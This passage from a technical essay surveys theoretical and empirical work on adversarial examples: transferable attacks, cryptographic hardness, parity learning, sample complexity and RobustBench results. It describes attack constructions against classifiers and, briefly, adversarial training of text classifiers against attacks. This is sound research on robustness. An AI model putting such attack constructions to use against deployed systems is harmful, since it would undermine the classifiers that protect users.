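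A standard argument from game theory gets only part of the way from such a task to cryptography. Treat the choice of a classifier and the choice of an attack as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If every classifier, and every random mixture of classifiers, has a good attack, then some mixture of attacks works against all classifiers at once. For each time limit $T$, this gives a universal adversary $P_T$ that defeats every classifier running in time $T$. However, $P_T$ may need time polynomial in $T$. If it needs $T^2$ steps, fooling all classifiers that run for a million steps takes a trillion steps. Cryptography requires the reverse, a function that honest users can compute quickly but attackers with far more time cannot invert.

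The same obstacle appears in work on transferable attacks, which fool every model within some resource limit. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) require that defenders be unable to distinguish the attacker's inputs from ordinary data, but do not restrict those inputs to a small ball around a real one. They prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of three things: a transferable attack, a defence that either answers correctly or detects the attack, or a watermark, which is hidden behaviour that lets the owner recognise a model.

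Theorem 3 of Głuch and colleagues is a counterpart to Theorem 9.1. If the attacker has no more resources than the defenders it fools, a transferable attack gives two distributions that are far apart but that the defenders cannot distinguish. These can be the ordinary data and the attacker's inputs. A classifier that the attacker could have learned makes few errors on the ordinary data and at least twice as many on the attacker's inputs. An unbounded algorithm that knows the true labels can therefore tell long batches apart by counting the classifier's errors, but the defenders cannot. Głuch and colleagues point out that pseudorandom generators do not follow automatically, because generating the two distributions requires samples of the learning task. Theorem 9.1 needs its extra condition for the same reason.

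*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) initially compared defences that detect attacks with defences that answer correctly despite them. Its current version shows that the earlier result does not need watermarks. Every learnable classification task has a transferable attack or a defence, provided the stronger side has quadratically more resources than its opponents.

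The proof again uses a game, in which the defender scores for labelling the attacker's input correctly and for distinguishing it from ordinary data. If attackers can keep the score low, a mixture of a few of them is a transferable attack. Otherwise, a mixture of defenders gives a defence that raises an alarm when it classifies the input as suspicious or labels it differently from the published classifier.

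Theorem 3 requires an attack no larger than the defenders it fools, but the attack from this game may be quadratically larger. The two results therefore cannot be combined to show that a classification task without a defence always yields cryptography. The missing step is the one that Degwekar and colleagues could not supply for adaptive adversaries.

In the other direction, Gluch and Goldwasser show that public-key encryption is enough to construct a transferable attack, whereas Głuch and colleagues had used fully homomorphic encryption, which is more powerful. An input contains a public key, an unencrypted bit $y$ and an encryption of $y$, and its true label is the encrypted bit. The attacker replaces the unencrypted bit with a random one. This is the label-bit device again, without an error-correcting code. They can also extend any learning task by attaching an encrypted 0 to every natural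 input and reversing the true label when the encrypted bit is 1. An attacker who attaches an encrypted random bit instead fools every efficient defender.

The game argument fails for generative tasks because an input has many acceptable answers, so two different answers do not prove that one is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser use several strong cryptographic assumptions to construct a generative task that, when the resource gap is below quadratic, has neither a transferable attack nor a defence consisting of a fixed model and detection rule. A defender who computes further after seeing the input can still answer correctly.

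### When the attacker has limited time

All the tasks so far use computational hardness against the learner or the classifier, whereas Garg and colleagues use it against the attacker, who would have to forge a digital signature. Their construction needs very short signatures, which they obtain from one-way functions that take exponential time to invert. This is a stronger assumption than the existence of ordinary one-way functions.

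They also combine their construction with the hard-to-learn tasks of Bubeck and colleagues and of Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan. In the resulting task, every classifier that an efficient learner finds is vulnerable to unbounded attackers, but some classifier is safe from efficient attackers. The learner can still use signatures, even though the task's hardness prevents it from finding a fully robust classifier.

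Limiting an attacker's computing power does not always prevent attacks. Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody had shown that if the coordinates of an input are independent of each other, an efficient attacker can find adversarial examples by changing only a vanishing share of them. Such data cannot contain a signature, because a signature depends on the rest of the input.

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse, assuming that an efficient program can generate the data and that unbounded attackers succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones against some classifier. For each input, they write a logical formula whose solutions are exactly the nearby misclassified points. An efficient method for solving these formulas would be an efficient attack, so some of the formulas must have solutions that no efficient algorithm finds. Combining many inputs into one formula widens the gap between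 unbounded and efficient attackers. If unbounded attackers succeed on half of all inputs and efficient ones on 1%, the formula can require misclassified points for 250 of 1,000 inputs. The resulting formulas almost always have a solution, but efficient algorithms have only a negligible chance of finding one.

This makes NP problems hard on average, but it does not give a one-way function, which requires a way to generate hard problems together with their solutions. In Theorem 9.1 the solution is the label, which the program chooses before it generates the input. Here the solution is an adversarial example, and the program that generates the formula does not produce one. Garg and colleagues leave open whether one-way functions follow in some other way.

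## Do these results say anything about classifiers for real data?

It is unclear whether the constructed tasks tell us anything about photographs, which nobody designed to be hard to classify. Two groups of researchers thought the tasks do, but drew opposite conclusions. In 2018 Bubeck and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples may be an "unavoidable byproduct of computational limitations of learning algorithms". A year later Degwekar and colleagues suggested that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient learner can find one, and "we just haven't figured out the right algorithm yet".

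### The two arguments

The pessimistic argument rules out other explanations for the failure to learn robust classifiers. People label photographs correctly despite small changes, so robust classifiers exist. If photographs resemble the output of a neural network of limited size, the sample bound of Bubeck and colleagues implies that a moderate number of examples is enough to determine one. Then either the computation is infeasible or nobody has found the right algorithm, and each broken defence makes the second explanation slightly less likely. Their constructed task also behaves as photographs do, since a simple linear rule is enough for clean inputs but statistical-query algorithms cannot efficiently find a robust classifier.

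Repeated failures to train a robust classifier may only reflect the methods people tried. Bubeck and colleagues discuss an example by Gilmer and colleagues, who trained neural networks to tell points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a larger one. The networks had adversarial examples near most points, yet an easily computed classifier that measures the distance from the centre solves the task robustly.

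The optimistic argument relies on the converse theorem, by which a hard task with efficiently generated data can be used to build a one-way function. If classifying photographs were such a task, someone could publish perturbed pictures that people can classify but no efficiently trained program can. Degwekar and colleagues would find it "very surprising" if image classification gave rise to public-key encryption, or even to one-way functions.

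The argument that it would be surprising to get public-key encryption from a natural task is weak, because such encryption needs a secret robust classifier, and a natural task does not come with one. Getting one-way functions from photographs would be less surprising, since most cryptographers believe that such functions exist, and a physical process that scrambles its starting conditions could plausibly be one.

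The converse also covers only universal adversaries, and not attacks tailored to one network, which matter most in practice. Learning to withstand tailored attacks on photographs could be infeasible even if that hardness gives no cryptography.

### What human vision proves

Degwekar and colleagues count human vision as evidence that natural tasks have efficient robust classifiers, because a brain has a limited size and recognises a picture in a fraction of a second. Human vision is weaker evidence that such classifiers can be learned efficiently. A child learns from a limited number of images, but evolution shaped the visual system over hundreds of millions of years and could have built in something that works like a trapdoor.

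People are not perfectly robust either. In a small study in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), people classified CIFAR-10 pictures in which an attack had changed each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. Their estimated accuracy was about 90%. In the other 10% of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The attack targeted a neural network, so one designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. So probably no classifier satisfies the 99% definition of robustness on CIFAR-10 at this radius, and some of the failures have nothing to do with computation.

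### Can neural networks learn parities?

The codeword tasks are easy on clean inputs because Gaussian elimination finds a parity check. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which is much worse at finding parities. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves this for networks with one hidden layer, trained from standard random starting weights with some noise added at each step. For any fixed parity of $k$ bits, such a network needs a number of steps exponential in $k$ to learn anything useful, even though $k+1$ hidden units are enough to compute the parity exactly.

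This happens because the gradient is almost zero. The gradient depends on how strongly the parity correlates with whether a hidden unit is active. Flipping one input bit always reverses the parity but seldom switches the unit on or off, so the inputs that activate the unit split almost evenly between the two labels. For a parity of 500 bits and random weights, the typical correlation is below $2\cdot10^{-27}$. The noise is much larger than this signal, so the weights drift at random.

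Other training setups can do better. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that ordinary networks efficiently learn parities of a constant number of bits, but fail when both the number of bits in the parity and the number left out grow. For the parity of all the bits, it finds that learning depends on the starting weights. Weights of random sign and equal size work, but adding enough Gaussian noise to them prevents learning. Shoshani and Shamir also mention contrived networks that learn any parity because gradient descent makes them carry out Gaussian elimination. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a much better learning guarantee for parity when the training data include the intermediate steps of the calculation, but a labelled codeword contains no such steps.

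These results are about uniformly random inputs, and codewords are not uniformly random. But in a random code of dimension 1000, the bits at 1001 positions that determine the input are uniformly random, and the class is typically the parity of about 500 of them. A network can also use the other positions, but they probably don't help enough, so an ordinary network would probably fail the codeword task even without an adversary.

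On photographs, by contrast, networks do very well until somebody perturbs the input. The tasks with a label bit match this pattern better, since a network would quickly learn to rely on that bit and an adversary could then erase it. Some researchers similarly attribute adversarial examples to networks relying on features that predict the class well but that small changes destroy. So the tasks that Degwekar and colleagues consider less natural may be the better model of image classification.

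Parities also weaken the pessimistic argument, because the standard training method fails on them even though an efficient algorithm solves them in about a second.

### Hardness at the size of a photograph

Asymptotic hardness results give little information about inputs of a fixed size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 eight-bit values, or 24,576 bits. At about that length, the LPN task with planted checks and the published parameters is easy to break. Shoshani and Shamir's theorem applies only from about 2220 bits for a million training steps, unit noise and the smallest network that can compute the parity of all the bits. In experiments, however, gradient descent fails on much shorter inputs.

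Size alone does not rule out hardness for larger pictures. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is about 150 kilobytes, more than the 123-kilobyte inputs of the LWE example. However, photographs may vary in far fewer ways than their size suggests. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the natural images of one class form a set with only about 20 dimensions. LWE with 20 unknowns would be easy to solve. The analogy is loose, because 20 real numbers can hold much more than 20 bits of information, and one of the paper's two methods tends to underestimate the dimension.

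Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. They sampled images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images fill about 3060 of the 3072 dimensions of image space. Nearly every image is therefore close to others that the network confidently assigns to a different class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust. This describes fragile networks but doesn't explain why training produces them, so it is compatible with either argument.

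### Is there enough data?

Work from August and September 2026 greatly weakens the explanation that robust learning needs more data. The results are stated in terms of the VC dimension $v$, the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For lines in the plane, $v$ is three. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, ordinary learning to an error rate $\alpha$ takes on the order of $v/\alpha$ samples in the worst case. The best previous bound for robust learning was exponential in $v$.

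Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduced the required number of training samples to order $v/\alpha$ for every kind of perturbation, provided some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. Bagging draws many random samples from the training data, fits a separate classifier to be robust on each sample, and takes a majority vote. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* independently reached the same bound with random subsets. It also gives the best possible rate when no classifier in the class is perfectly robust.

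Voting helps because a single error anywhere in the ball around an input counts as a failure. Suppose 101 classifiers each mislabel one point in a ball of 5051 points, and no two mislabel the same point. All 101 fail on this input, but at least 100 of them are right at every point, so their majority vote is robust there. A single classifier fitted to the training data, which is roughly what adversarial training produces, can fail no matter how many samples it gets, even for some classes of VC dimension 1.

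In the worst case over all data distributions, then, robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning, up to a constant, but it can need more on a particular distribution. Linear classifiers in 3072 dimensions have VC dimension 3073, so in the worst case both kinds of learning take thousands of samples. On the two Gaussian clouds of Schmidt and colleagues, ordinary learning takes one sample and robust learning about 55, ignoring constants. Both numbers are far below the worst case, so they are consistent with it. Photographs could have a similar gap. The worst-case bounds give little information about the large networks used for photographs, because the VC dimension of these networks typically far exceeds the number of training pictures.

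Synthetic pictures provide more direct evidence. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, one training method reaches 57.09% accuracy under attack without synthetic pictures, and 67.73% with 20 million of them and a network of similar size. If the program that makes the pictures learned only from the original training set, they contain no new information about photographs, so the original data must have been enough to produce the better classifier. This suggests that the earlier training was limited by its algorithm or amount of computation, not by a shortage of data.

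### Efficient learning for simple classes

As Montasser points out, the bagging results imply that efficient robust learning is possible if an efficient algorithm can fit a robust classifier to a given set of examples. The number of fits needed can be exponential in the VC dimension for some artificial classes, but it is proportional to the VC dimension for linear classifiers.

Fitting a robust linear classifier is easy when one exists. Such a classifier, also called a halfspace, gives the label $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of $w\cdot x+b$. An adversary who can change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ can move this score by at most $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. A training example $x$ with label $y$ is therefore safe exactly when

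$$y\,(w\cdot x+b)>\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i| .$$

For example, $w=(3,-1)$ and $b=0$ give the point $(1,1)$ a score of 2. Changing each coordinate by up to 0.4 can lower the score by at most 1.6, which leaves the label unchanged, but changing each by 0.6 can lower it by 2.4 and reverse the label. Linear programming, a standard efficient method, can find a $w$ and $b$ that satisfy these conditions for all the training examples.

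If no linear classifier fits all the labels, finding one that is nearly as accurate as the best is hard even without an adversary. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) lists this among the learning problems that researchers have shown to be hard if LPN is hard.

LWE also gives hardness results for simple classes. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, considers juntas, which are functions that depend on only a few of their $N$ input bits, and decision trees, which ask about one bit at a time. The best known algorithms learn juntas on $\log_2N$ bits, and trees with $N$ leaves, in time $N^{O(\log N)}$. If LWE takes fully exponential time, no learner can do it in time

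$$N^{o\left(\log N/(\log\log N)^2\right)} .$$

Hu's subexponential algorithm doesn't refute this assumption, because it doesn't cover Vardi's combination of a modulus of $n^2$ and errors of width about $\sqrt n$. Vardi also rules out polynomial-time learning of both classes under a weaker assumption, for example that LWE takes more than $2^{O(n^{0.51})}$ time.

These results concern ordinary learning on unperturbed inputs. The same classes are also hard to learn robustly, since ordinary learning is robust learning with radius zero, but the difficulty doesn't come from an adversary. The learner also has to succeed on every input distribution, including ones built from LWE samples. People fit decision trees to real data every day, so a class can be hard in this sense and still be useful. The bound is also weak at ordinary sizes. For $N=1{,}000{,}000$, $\log_2N$ is about 20 and $(\log_2\log_2N)^2$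 is about 19, so their ratio is close to 1 and, ignoring constants, the bound rules out only learners that take at most about $N$ steps.

### How robust are image classifiers now?

RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that tailor the perturbation to each network. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy falls from 94.78% to 0% when the attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The best robust accuracy rose from 44.04% for a 2018 entry to 65.87% in late 2020 and 73.71% in 2024. The CIFAR-10 list has no newer entries. RobustBench's best result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, is 42.66%.

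These figures are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. One network scored 75.28% on the standard test but only 73.10% against a stronger attack. Robust networks are also less accurate than ordinary ones on clean pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or similar design and found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the same 8/255 limit.

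Training methods are still improving. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a small network trained with a low-compute form of adversarial training, which is higher than the 2018 result for a much larger network.

The best result shows that CIFAR-10 is not hard in the sense of the converse theorem, unless a much stronger attack exists. That theorem requires a universal adversary that limits every efficient learner to at most 60% accuracy on a task with two classes. If we divide the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, a network that gives the right class on 73.71% of the attacked pictures also gives the right group at least that often, even though the attack was tailored to it. In the codeword tasks, by contrast, efficient learners can't do noticeably better than guessing.

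A milder computational barrier could still lie between today's 74% robust accuracy and the human 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching human performance with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited data. That is roughly a billion times as many as their best network used, and would take about 3000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. They conclude that progress requires better algorithms and network designs, not just more computation.

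Scaling looks more encouraging for text. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training was needed to reduce an attack's success rate on text classifiers to 10%. Larger models needed less adversarial training relative to the computation spent on their original training. In the spam-filtering experiment, however, models of every size missed the target when trained against a weaker attack.

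Steady gains therefore count against the strongest form of the pessimistic argument, but they don't establish the optimistic one. The hardness theorems describe how the required computation grows with input size, whereas CIFAR-10 images always have 3072 numbers. A more relevant experiment would fix the robust accuracy and the perturbation size, and measure how the computation needed for training grows with image resolution.
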